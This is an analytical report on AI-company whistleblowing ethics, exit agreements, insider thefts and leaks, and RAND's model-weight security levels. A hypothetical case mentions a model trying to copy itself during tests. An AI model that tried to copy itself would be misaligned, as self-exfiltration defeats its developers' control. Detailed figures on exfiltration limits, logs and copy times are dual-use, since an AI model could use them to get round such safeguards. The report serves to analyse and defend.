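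Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argues more broadly that the standard theory does not fit what people know about real whistleblowers. His test case is Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who testified to the presidential commission on the Challenger space shuttle disaster. His testimony came too late to save the crew, though a defender of De George could reply that it might have saved a later one. Davis instead bases the duty to speak out on complicity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, he holds that an employee must speak out when she believes that the firm is doing something seriously wrong and that her own work will contribute to the wrong unless she publicly reveals what she knows. In the 1996 paper, Davis adds that her beliefs must be justified and true.

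This account also has a result that many readers find strange. Because it applies only to people who still work for the firm, Edward Snowden and the tobacco-industry insider Jeffrey Wigand would not count as whistleblowers.

Ines promised secrecy before she saw the model try to copy itself. She gave up her freedom to discuss Halden's business, but it is hard to see how she could also have given up other people's claim to a warning. Under De George's conditions, she may go public if the harm is serious enough and the board has heard her and done nothing, though nine days is a short time to exhaust a company's internal channels. She probably has no duty to go public, because her manager's explanation, a fault in the test setup, could leave an impartial observer undecided, and she can't show that publicity would prevent anything. The case for a duty is stronger on Davis's account, because she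 ran the trials and Halden is using the rest of her results to reassure the public, so her own work helps to mislead people. That would be wrong even if the manager were right about the fault, since an honest report would have included the six results along with his explanation.

De George's conditions concern going public. A confidential report to a regulator exposes less, so it seems reasonable to require less before an employee may make one.

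Suppose that Tomas, a colleague of hers, merely thinks that Halden should not sell its model to advertisers. He has learned of no hidden danger, and his promise still binds him. His case doesn't meet De George's first condition, and he could use Davis's account only if he could justify the belief that selling to advertisers is a serious wrong. But he doesn't need any secrets to argue against the policy. A confidentiality agreement lets him criticise it in public using public facts, whereas a non-disparagement agreement would forbid that criticism too.

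The line is harder to draw for staff who think it dangerous to build more capable models at all. They believe the harm would be serious, but most of their argument is already public and many competent people reject it. Such a general belief seems to justify loud criticism and resignation more than handing over files. The case for disclosure is stronger when the company has hidden a particular test result, because outsiders can't weigh it until somebody shows it to them.

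Some business ethicists also hold that employees owe their firm loyalty apart from any contract, while others see only an exchange of labour for money. This dispute matters less for AI staff because they have usually signed an explicit promise. Classified work raises a further problem, since one official who publishes a state secret overrides a decision the government made on everybody's behalf. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, calls this "political vigilantism" but thinks it can be justifiable if the leaker acts with suitable restraint and exposes something the public ought to know and debate.

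### Do oaths change what people do?

Some people in business already take oaths of honesty, such as the MBA Oath and the Dutch Banker's Oath. Earlier studies of whether such oaths work had mixed results, according to IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025). The largest test so far is *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, by Zickfeld, Ścigała, Elbæk and colleagues (2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The team asked 44 expert researchers to propose, evaluate and select oaths, which produced a final set of 21. They then recruited 21,506 people in Britain and the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants took one of the oaths or none, then played an online tax game with real money at stake.

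Ten of the 21 oaths significantly improved tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The other eleven had no statistically significant effect. The Prague University of Economics and Business' *Management summary Research Study* reports that neither experts nor laypeople could reliably predict which oaths would work best, though the experts did somewhat better. So a company that drafts its own oath shouldn't assume that it will work.

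The experiment tested honesty, not secrecy. Participants took an oath and almost immediately faced a small temptation in a game where the honest choice was clear. An AI company's employee would have to keep a secret for years, perhaps despite a competitor's salary offer, and might come to think that keeping it was wrong. The two promises can even conflict, since an oath of secrecy gives an employee one more reason to withhold information from a regulator that an oath of honesty would encourage them to disclose. The 8.5 points are therefore no basis for lowering the leak rate in the previous section's formula.

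Some testimony suggests that oaths of secrecy make people less likely to disclose secrets. Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1971 leaked the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, argues in *Secrecy and National Security Whistleblowing* that the promise to keep state secrets becomes "virtually part of one's core identity". Officials take pride in being trusted, and breaking the promise threatens their self-respect and their standing among their peers. Ellsberg thinks this inhibits disclosure in a way that ordinary promises do not. His observation fits the decades of silence from Bletchley Park's staff, who had signed the Official Secrets Act. But they also risked prosecution and shared a strong wartime loyalty, so it's impossible to tell how much the signature itself contributed.

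If Ellsberg is right, the effect is worrying as well as useful, because the pride in being trustworthy that discourages officials from gossiping would also discourage them from reporting evidence of a crime.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 the public learned how far OpenAI had gone to keep its former staff quiet. It pays employees partly in equity, a stake in the company that they earn in stages, as it "vests". For many long-serving staff, this equity was worth far more than their savings.

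Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work). The company's exit papers asked him to promise not to disparage it. He refused, expecting to lose equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal left him free to criticise the company, but he was still bound by a confidentiality agreement.

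On 17 May Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox published the terms (quoted in Willison, 2024). The agreement forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who declined to sign it or later broke it could lose all their vested equity, which was "likely worth millions of dollars".

Employers often offer severance pay in exchange for a promise like this, and a departing employee can turn it down without losing anything they already have. OpenAI instead threatened to take back what people had already earned. Because signatories could not mention the agreement, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they had no complaints or because they had signed. Saunders, for example, who had resigned in February, answered "no comment" when asked why.

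Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. In the statement, which Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes, he also wrote that the provision should never have been in any document and that he had not known about it, adding "this is on me." Vox then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. He may not have read everything he signed, but the documents make his claim of ignorance harder to accept. It also matters little that OpenAI never carried out the threat, because the threat alone could pressure people to sign.

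Within days OpenAI backed down and told Vox that it was contacting former employees who had signed a standard exit agreement, to say that it would not cancel their vested equity and was releasing them from their non-disparagement obligations. As worded, this covered only "standard" agreements, and if OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee, both promises stayed in force. Some observers doubted that every former employee had received the message, and anyone still under the old terms could not safely say so.

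### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after the Vox story, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo and Saunders. The other two came from Google DeepMind, and one of them had previously worked at Anthropic. The four signatories still at OpenAI withheld their names, as did two of the former OpenAI employees. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

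The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the public. Insiders could share this information, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the company. The signatories considered ordinary whistleblower protection insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. Section 1833 is also limited to reports of illegal activity.

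They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with those bodies or with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
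4. It will not retaliate against staff who publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle goes furthest, because it would excuse some breaches of confidentiality. Under the letter's conditions, staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists. Until then, they should remain free to go to the public. De George also wants employees to try internal channels first, but those channels end with the board, whereas the letter's process would reach people outside the company. That seems a clear improvement where the board itself might be the problem.

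The letter doesn't specify who decides whether a process is "adequate", and a company and a worried employee will often disagree about that. It also doesn't specify what should happen when the evidence of a danger is itself a trade secret. A table like Ines's would be fairly easy to publish under these principles. They would give less help to a researcher who could demonstrate a danger only by revealing the training method behind it, because the third principle protects the method and the fourth doesn't address the conflict.

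Anthropic changed its terms soon afterwards. In July 2024 it acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, told the people who had signed them that they were free to say so, and promised not to enforce the clauses against anyone raising safety concerns. In October it added a general rule to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages dangerous capabilities. Under that rule, no non-disparagement clause would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public or from revealing that the clause existed.

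These reforms, like OpenAI's, allowed criticism of the company but left confidentiality agreements in force. If Ines resigned from Halden on similar terms, she could tell a newspaper that she thought the release was reckless. If Halden replied that its safety report showed nothing of the kind, she would still breach her contract by producing the table to prove her point.

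## What does the record of thefts and leaks at AI companies show?

Employees who break a promise of secrecy rarely announce it, so the public learns about thefts and leaks at AI companies from court files, company statements and the press. The main cases are few, recent and all American. They can be sorted by whether the employee was helping a foreign state, starting a company or joining a rival, acting on conscience, or being careless. The sorting is rough because the two sides often dispute the motive.

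| Person and role | Motive | Material | How long | How it came to light | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, software engineer at Google | New venture; prosecutors failed to prove a state motive | More than 1,000 confidential files on AI chips and supercomputers | Uploads over almost a year, 2022–23 | Google learned of his start-up and searched his upload history | Seven trade-secret convictions; sentence of just under a year; appeal pending |
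| Abdulrahman Alfozan, engineer at OpenAI | In dispute; prosecutors point to Saudi contacts | Allegedly, recordings of dozens of meetings and a photograph of a confidential document | Allegedly about three weeks, September 2026 | Staff found a recorder behind a television | Not-guilty plea to one eavesdropping charge; trial due in January 2027 |
| Xuechen Li, engineer at xAI | Rival employer, according to xAI | Allegedly, confidential files about its Grok models | Allegedly days, July 2025 | A review of security logs, according to xAI | Civil suit, filed August 2025 |
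| Leopold Aschenbrenner, researcher at OpenAI | Safety concerns, by his account | A document on preparing for advanced AI | One disclosure | An internal investigation | Dismissal in April 2024; no public charge |
| Unnamed staff at Anthropic | Carelessness | Nearly 3,000 unpublished files; later, the source code of a coding tool | Unclear for the files; hours for the code | Outsiders noticed | No known case against anyone |
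| A worker at an Anthropic contractor, with others | Curiosity, reportedly | Use of the Mythos Preview model, but not its weights | About two weeks, April 2026 | A press report | Company investigation |

### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Google hired Ding, a Chinese national, in 2019, and his job gave him access to confidential information about the data centres where the company trains large models. From May 2022 to May 2023 he uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described Google's specialised AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer, and a custom networking card. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. The trial evidence covered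 over 2,000 pages.

According to the original indictment of March 2024, Ding pasted material from Google's files into the notes app on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

Meanwhile, by about June 2022, Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a November 2023 document in which Zhisuan cited experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that Ding told Google about neither company, and that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his Google badge several times to make it look as if he was at the office.

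According to the indictment, Google discovered Ding's main theft about 19 months after his first upload. In early December 2023, the company noticed him uploading more files. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the material. A few days later he downloaded the files he had uploaded earlier to his personal computer. Google searched his past network activity and found those uploads only at the end of the month, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. Google therefore found the main theft because Ding had promoted his company in public, and a more discreet thief might have gone undetected.

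In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charge also requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Roman Rozhavsky, an assistant director of the FBI, called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026).

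On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He held that the evidence could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that, between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Some of the most striking evidence of such an aim dates from later. In late 2023, for instance, Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he would help China to build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". On the judge's reading, Ding belongs with people who steal for a new venture, even if the Chinese state might eventually have gained from the theft.

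On 1 September Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. The standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. A sentence like this probably won't do much to deter somebody who expects to found a valuable company and doubts that anyone will notice the theft.

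Ding is appealing. The US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that five entities were sanctioned.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the recorder at OpenAI

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen and US permanent resident, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. He denies the charge against him, and no court has yet tested the evidence.

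OpenAI's staff found a recorder in an executive conference room on about 30 September 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). It was in a USB port on the back of a television, wrapped in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI concluded it had been there for about two days. The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) describes it as a thumb-sized, Chinese-made circuit board with a microphone and a memory card. It was hobbyist equipment, but executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Alfozan had no authority to attend meetings there.

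OpenAI said it used its own AI models to identify who had planted the device. Prosecutors say the employee returned to the room on 5 October to check on it, and ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) includes an image from the hidden camera that allegedly filmed him. That day, security staff also found a bag elsewhere in the building containing his documents, wallet and a second, similar recorder, according to RMF24's *Podsłuch w sercu OpenAI. Urządzenie ukryto za telewizorem*, citing the BBC. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day.

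In a court memorandum in mid-October, prosecutors claimed that he had used his wife's account with an AI chatbot to research how to build and encrypt such a recorder, and that his phone held photographs of at least one other concealed device. They also described notes suggesting that he meant to retrieve the devices before leaving the company, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

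Alfozan was about to fly to Saudi Arabia with his family, on one-way tickets for 12 October. The route went through Istanbul, according to *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026). Prosecutors say that after the arrest, a Saudi military official paid for Alfozan's wife and baby son to fly out. But Alfozan was also about to start two months of parental leave, which is an ordinary reason to travel.

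In a filing on 23 November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI throughout September, many about "what may be trade secrets". He had allegedly sorted the files by date, renamed them by subject, used AI to transcribe some and uploaded at least a few to the file-sharing service Dropbox. His phone contained a photograph of what looked like the confidential terms of a partnership between OpenAI and another company, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). At a hearing the next day, a prosecutor said there were 540 recordings.

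Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei* relays the Financial Times' account of the filing, which gives a total of more than 160 hours of recordings, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. If that total is right, the recorder behind the television cannot have captured it all in the 48 hours between 28 and 30 September. Alfozan had either made recordings earlier or used other devices, and either would mean that OpenAI had missed something for weeks.

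#### The Saudi contacts

Prosecutors say Alfozan exchanged WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join an AI initiative in the kingdom. "Saudi needs you more than the US!" the contact wrote in May. Alfozan agreed, but said he would not leave until his stock vested. He had received a $2.2 million equity grant when he joined, in addition to an annual salary of $385,000.

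According to the same Financial Times account, in August and September he was also in touch with officials of the Saudi communications ministry, including the minister, Abdullah Alswaha. He allegedly repeatedly asked one of OpenAI's internal AI tools about the company's meetings with that ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund.

His lawyers reply that he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and that he gave investigators access to his phone. They portray him as merely an over-curious tinkerer. He was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, the Saudi press had praised him as a technology pioneer, and the minister had attended a round table he hosted in San Francisco. He would therefore have known officials anyway, and the contacts alone prove little. They look more suspicious alongside the searches about Saudi meetings, but someone seeking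 a good job in Riyadh might have made the same searches without any instruction from a government. In that case, he would belong with people who take secrets for a new employer.

On 27 October a grand jury indicted the engineer on only one count, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. In mid-November prosecutors conceded that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. A week later one of the prosecutors told the court that the engineer's computer contained trade-secret material. Both statements can be true, because to prove theft the government would also have to show that he meant to benefit someone other than OpenAI.

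Magistrate judge Alex Tse refused Alfozan bail in October because he saw a significant risk that Alfozan would flee, but released him on a $1 million bond on 24 November. Infobae's *Un juez libera bajo fianza de USD 1 millón al ingeniero acusado* (2026) reports that Tse said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," and added that eavesdropping where Sam Altman holds his meetings was not a normal activity. Alfozan has to wear an ankle monitor, keep to a curfew and avoid talking to OpenAI's employees. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence wants to postpone it.

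OpenAI said after the arrest that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. But 160 hours of executives' conversation could be valuable to a competitor or a government negotiating with the company.

### Taking secrets to a rival

xAI, which is now SpaceX's AI division, sued Li in August 2025. It claims that he copied confidential files to a personal device in July, after selling about $7 million of his stock in the company and accepting a job at OpenAI. It also says that he tried to cover his tracks and later admitted taking files. A judge soon issued a temporary order that kept him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order preserves the position while a case proceeds and does not establish that he stole anything. xAI also had a commercial interest in keeping an experienced engineer away from a competitor.

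If xAI's account is accurate, it used its logs to detect the copying within about three weeks, far sooner than Google discovered Ding's main uploads. But logs can only be used to detect copied files, not a training method that a researcher remembers and takes to a new employer. Trade secrets are also often hard to distinguish from an employee's general skills, so a lot of information probably passes between AI companies in ways that nobody could prosecute.

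In a second criminal case involving Google, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Indictment* (2026) charges Samaneh Ghandali, Mohammadjavad Khosravi and Soroor Ghandali with conspiracy to steal trade secrets, twelve counts of theft or attempted theft, and obstruction. The charges do not establish that the defendants did these things or, if they did, whom they wanted to help.

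### Was Aschenbrenner a leaker?

In 2023 Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo at OpenAI titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He feared that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. The Indian Express reports that he gave the memo to some board members later that year, after an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details of its GPT-4 model.

OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures that advanced AI would need. He said he had sent it to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he considered sensitive. By his account, OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028, and told him that his memo to the board about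 security was part of the reason for firing him. The company denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

An outsider cannot tell who is right without seeing the document and OpenAI's investigation file. If Aschenbrenner's description is fair, the disclosure was a leak in the contractual sense but did little damage, because a planning date would hardly help a rival build anything. It would also show that a company can use the word "leak" loosely. Ding and Aschenbrenner both sent non-public information outside their companies, but Ding kept designs for a supercomputer, while Aschenbrenner shared a draft about safety. A dismissal also proves little by itself, because an employer needs far less evidence to fire somebody than a prosecutor needs to convict them. This applies to Aschenbrenner's dismissal and to those of three OpenAI researchers in October 2026.

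Surprisingly few other known disclosures of how a model works or behaves were motivated by conscience. The signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter revealed no such details. The exit papers that Vox published in 2024 presumably came from someone who thought the terms were wrong, but they concerned employment, not a model. The public record would look much the same whether staff with safety worries mostly keep their promises or talk to officials and journalists who protect them.

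### Accidents at Anthropic

In March 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft announcement of its Mythos model, in a data store that anybody could search. The company blamed human error in setting up the system that manages its website. A few days later it released an update to Claude Code, its programming tool, with a file that let outsiders reconstruct about half a million lines of the tool's source code. Anthropic called this a packaging mistake and said the mistake had exposed no customer data or credentials.

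The code Anthropic leaked was for a tool, not the underlying model, so the damage was limited. But people copied it within hours, and Anthropic had no way to get it back. Mistakes were enough to cause the leak, without any disloyalty, so screening staff for debts, grudges or foreign contacts would not have identified whoever was responsible.

The access to Mythos Preview is harder to classify. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected organisations in April 2026 because it was unusually good at finding security flaws. According to Bloomberg, a few members of a private online forum began using it on the day of the announcement, partly by guessing where it was hosted and partly by using access that one of them had through work for an Anthropic contractor. They reportedly wanted to try out a new model rather than attack anyone. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that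 the activity had reached its own systems.

Using a model is also a lesser breach than copying it, since the company can close the account. None of the cases above includes a proven theft of weights by an employee. But in 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved outside researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted a copy online.

### What is missing from the record

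The record leaves out thieves who were never caught, and there is no good way to estimate how many there are. The known ones are probably not typical. Ding promoted his start-up in public, and whoever planted the recorder at OpenAI left it where staff could find it. More careful thieves may have gone unnoticed, as at Los Alamos.

Companies also decide what the public learns. A prosecution can force a company to discuss its secrets in court and admit that its security failed, so it may prefer to dismiss a suspect quietly. OpenAI did not announce the 2023 hack, and the public learned of it from the New York Times more than a year later. Even when an incident is public, accounts can differ. In late October 2026, a security start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached chat channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. According to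 The Indian Express, Anthropic's spokesperson described the data as including some business contacts and a set of basic account records. That intrusion came from outside, but a company is just as free to choose how it describes a theft or leak by an employee.

The criminal cases also give a distorted picture of who steals. Ding and Alfozan are both foreign citizens, but the FBI treats foreign theft of AI secrets as one of its highest counterintelligence priorities, so investigators look hardest for foreign connections and will find more of them. Even without that bias, two defendants would be too few to show that foreign staff are less trustworthy, especially when nobody knows how many foreign and American employees had the same access and took nothing.

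Without such a count, these cases also can't be used to estimate p, the yearly chance that one person discloses a secret. Suppose, for illustration, that two thefts came to light over three years. If 10,000 people had access to the material and companies caught every thief, p would be about 0.00007. If only 1,000 people had access and companies caught one thief in ten, p would be about 0.007, a hundred times higher. For a group of 1,000 people over five years, the chance of at least one theft would be 28% at the lower figure and practically 100% at the higher one.

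## How do access controls limit what one employee can take?

Nobody can measure how likely a given employee is to steal, so a developer has good reason to limit what each one could take. Access controls limit theft of a model's weights fairly well, but they are much less effective for ideas, because researchers have to understand a method to work on it.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), sets out the usual standard. It defines five security levels, graded by the strongest attacker that a system would probably withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

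| Level | Attacker | Main demands that bear on insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Only relevant groups of staff can reach the weights, and a log records who does |
| SL2 | A capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops; staff log in with hardware security keys |
| SL3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Caps on how many people have access, two approvals, interfaces that resist copying, background checks |
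| SL4 | A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's resources | Hardware limits on outgoing data, weights encrypted in use, no individual or pair able to reach the machines without further approval |
| SL5 | A thousand specialists with several years, up to $1 billion and a state's resources | Weights isolated from outside networks, supervised physical access for everyone |

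RAND's security level 2 (SL2) does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 is the first level meant to stop a disgruntled employee. An employee working for a leading intelligence agency is harder to stop and falls under SL4 or SL5. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach and expected that a company would need help from the national security community to achieve it.

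These lists record what experts thought would be enough. RAND interviewed about 30 of them, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists, but did not test the levels by attempting thefts. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about the higher levels, with some thinking that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker and others that no system could seriously hinder a top state's priority operation. So a company that claims to meet SL3 is telling outsiders which measures it has adopted, but how well they would prevent theft remains a matter of judgement.

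### Who can reach the weights

The simplest control is to give fewer people access. For SL3, RAND suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights with limited output, at most 50 should work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to make copies. Access also lapses unless somebody renews it.

At an illustrative leak rate of one in a thousand per person per year, the earlier formula puts the five-year chance of theft at 99% if 1,000 people can copy the weights and about 10% if only 20 can. The company still has to trust those 20, and the cut achieves little if there is a forgotten second copy on a poorly guarded server. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

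Two-party authorisation, which requires a second person to approve a sensitive action, offers some protection against the people who keep their access. RAND recommends at least two approvers for any change to sensitive code, with no emergency override, and several for each full copy of the weights, including an executive such as the chief information security officer. Suppose each of the 20 people who keep access has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of being willing to steal. The chance that at least one is willing is about 2%, but the chance that at least two are is about 0.02%.

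In practice the gain would be smaller. Colleagues who share a grievance or a cause may find each other, and a busy reviewer may approve a request without reading it properly. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that guards the weights can take effect, which gives more people a chance to object. (The same rule can help to prevent secret changes to a model, which the next section covers.)

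### Using the weights without copying them

Most employees who work with a model need to query it or train it on new data, and neither task requires them to read the weights. RAND's SL3 security level therefore stops even authorised users from opening the weight files. RAND describes several ways for them to work without doing so.

Researchers can work with the weights through an interface that takes in and returns text, or carries out standard training steps, once the security team has certified that the weights would be hard to extract through it. Alternatively, a secure server can run any code a researcher uploads but send back very little data. For the most flexible work, researchers can use the weights however they like in a room whose computers have no outside connection, provided no phone or storage device goes in or out.

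RAND warns that code can leak the weights gradually without copying the file, so the approved interface is only as secure as the review of the code that uses it. The isolated room protects the weights because nobody can memorise a trillion numbers, but it doesn't stop an employee from remembering an idea.

RAND concedes that many existing tools for debugging and for interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, need full access to the weights and do not fit any of the approved arrangements. Some interpretability researchers look for signs that a model is dangerous, so restrictions meant to prevent theft could slow down the people best placed to find a problem.

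### How long does copying take?

A limit on outgoing data slows the copying of a model's weights because the files are so large. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or 8 million megabits, and the server that holds them can send at most 1 megabit per second. A full copy would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days of constant transmission. At the same rate, a one-megabyte description of a training method would take 8 seconds.

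RAND's own suggestions are much stricter than this. For SL4, RAND proposes limiting a year's total output to something like 5% of the size of the weights, but stresses that the right threshold needs more research. Its example of a secure research server for SL3 sends out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour.

| Limit on outgoing data | One terabyte of weights | One-megabyte description of a method |
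|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | about 93 days | 8 seconds |
| 5% of the weights per year | 20 years | about 10 minutes |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | about 285 years | 2.5 hours |

Whatever the limit on transfer speed, copying out the weights takes a million times as long as copying out a description of the method. A company could set the limit low enough to make stealing the weights hopeless, and an employee could still take the method within an afternoon.

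At a limit of 1 megabit per second, copying a terabyte of weights would take about 93 days, so the limit mainly gives the company time to notice. If the company detected the transfer within three weeks, as xAI says it did in Li's case, the thief would have less than a quarter of the weights. If detection took 19 months, as it did for Ding's main uploads from Google, the thief would have finished long before. RAND advises companies to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than they look, because a partial or less precise copy might still be useful. On that assumption, the theft would take about nine days at most.

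RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. One difficulty is that a public service has to send out a lot of text. A limit of 1 megabit per second allows about 31,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, at roughly four bytes per token. That is enough for some 600 customers who each receive 50 tokens a second, which would suit a research server but not a popular chatbot.

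### Logs and vetting

Logs record who used the weights and when. At SL2, staff can add to the logs but cannot edit them. SL3 adds automatic searches for unusual behaviour and manual checks of a sample, and RAND recommends telling employees about the monitoring to deter them. SL4 protects the logs in hardware, so even an administrator cannot rewrite them.

A log can't stop a theft unless somebody reads it, and a theft of ideas may look like ordinary work. Logs also expose well-meaning disclosures. In the invented Halden case, Ines's table of 200 trials might be 20 kilobytes and would pass through the 1-megabit limit in a sixth of a second. But if she opened it from a monitored system, Halden could probably work out who had sent it to the regulator.

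Vetting is meant to catch problems before anyone takes anything. For SL3, RAND recommends background checks on all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. For SL4, it recommends a programme comparable to the US military's for people who work with nuclear weapons. RAND also cites a US Defense Department report which found that, in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This is a good reason to train staff to report concerns, though it also suggests that in most cases nobody noticed.

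A background check can't reveal that an employee will have a change of heart or be deceived. RAND points out that a hostile state can use an employee without identifying itself. Its agents can pretend to share the employee's ideals, such as more openness or slower AI development. An employee who would refuse a bribe from a foreign government might still help someone who seemed to be a fellow campaigner.

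### Weights that stay encrypted in use

Ordinary encryption protects weights stored on a disk or crossing a network. But a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and an administrator of that computer may then be able to read them.

Confidential computing is supposed to prevent a machine's administrator from reading the model's weights, though the administrator could still switch the machine off. A sealed area of the chip creates the decryption key and never releases it. RAND recommends that only code people have audited and signed in advance be able to run there. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and releases only the answer.

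RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step. In mid-2024, though, the technology wasn't ready for production use on AI chips, and existing versions did not protect against hardware tampering. It was still on the field's to-do list two years later. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services.

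Even with perfect access controls on the weights, the company would still rely on the people who write, audit and sign the approved code. Those controls also would not protect the methods that produced the weights.

### Why ideas are harder to protect

In July 2026, RAND published a second study, this time on those methods. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts and concluded that insights are much harder to contain than weights. The copying example partly explains why, but even 8 seconds overstates the protection, because an idea can leak without crossing a network. The experts thought that some of the most valuable insights, such as the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design that modern language models use, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

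Insights also exist in more places than weights. A training method may be in code, an internal document, a slide and the memory of everyone who helped develop it. A company can keep the weights on a few servers, but it can't control what its researchers remember. The experts considered human contact, including careless conversation and conference talks, the most serious threat, and judged that even the least capable attackers could feasibly obtain insights through former employees.

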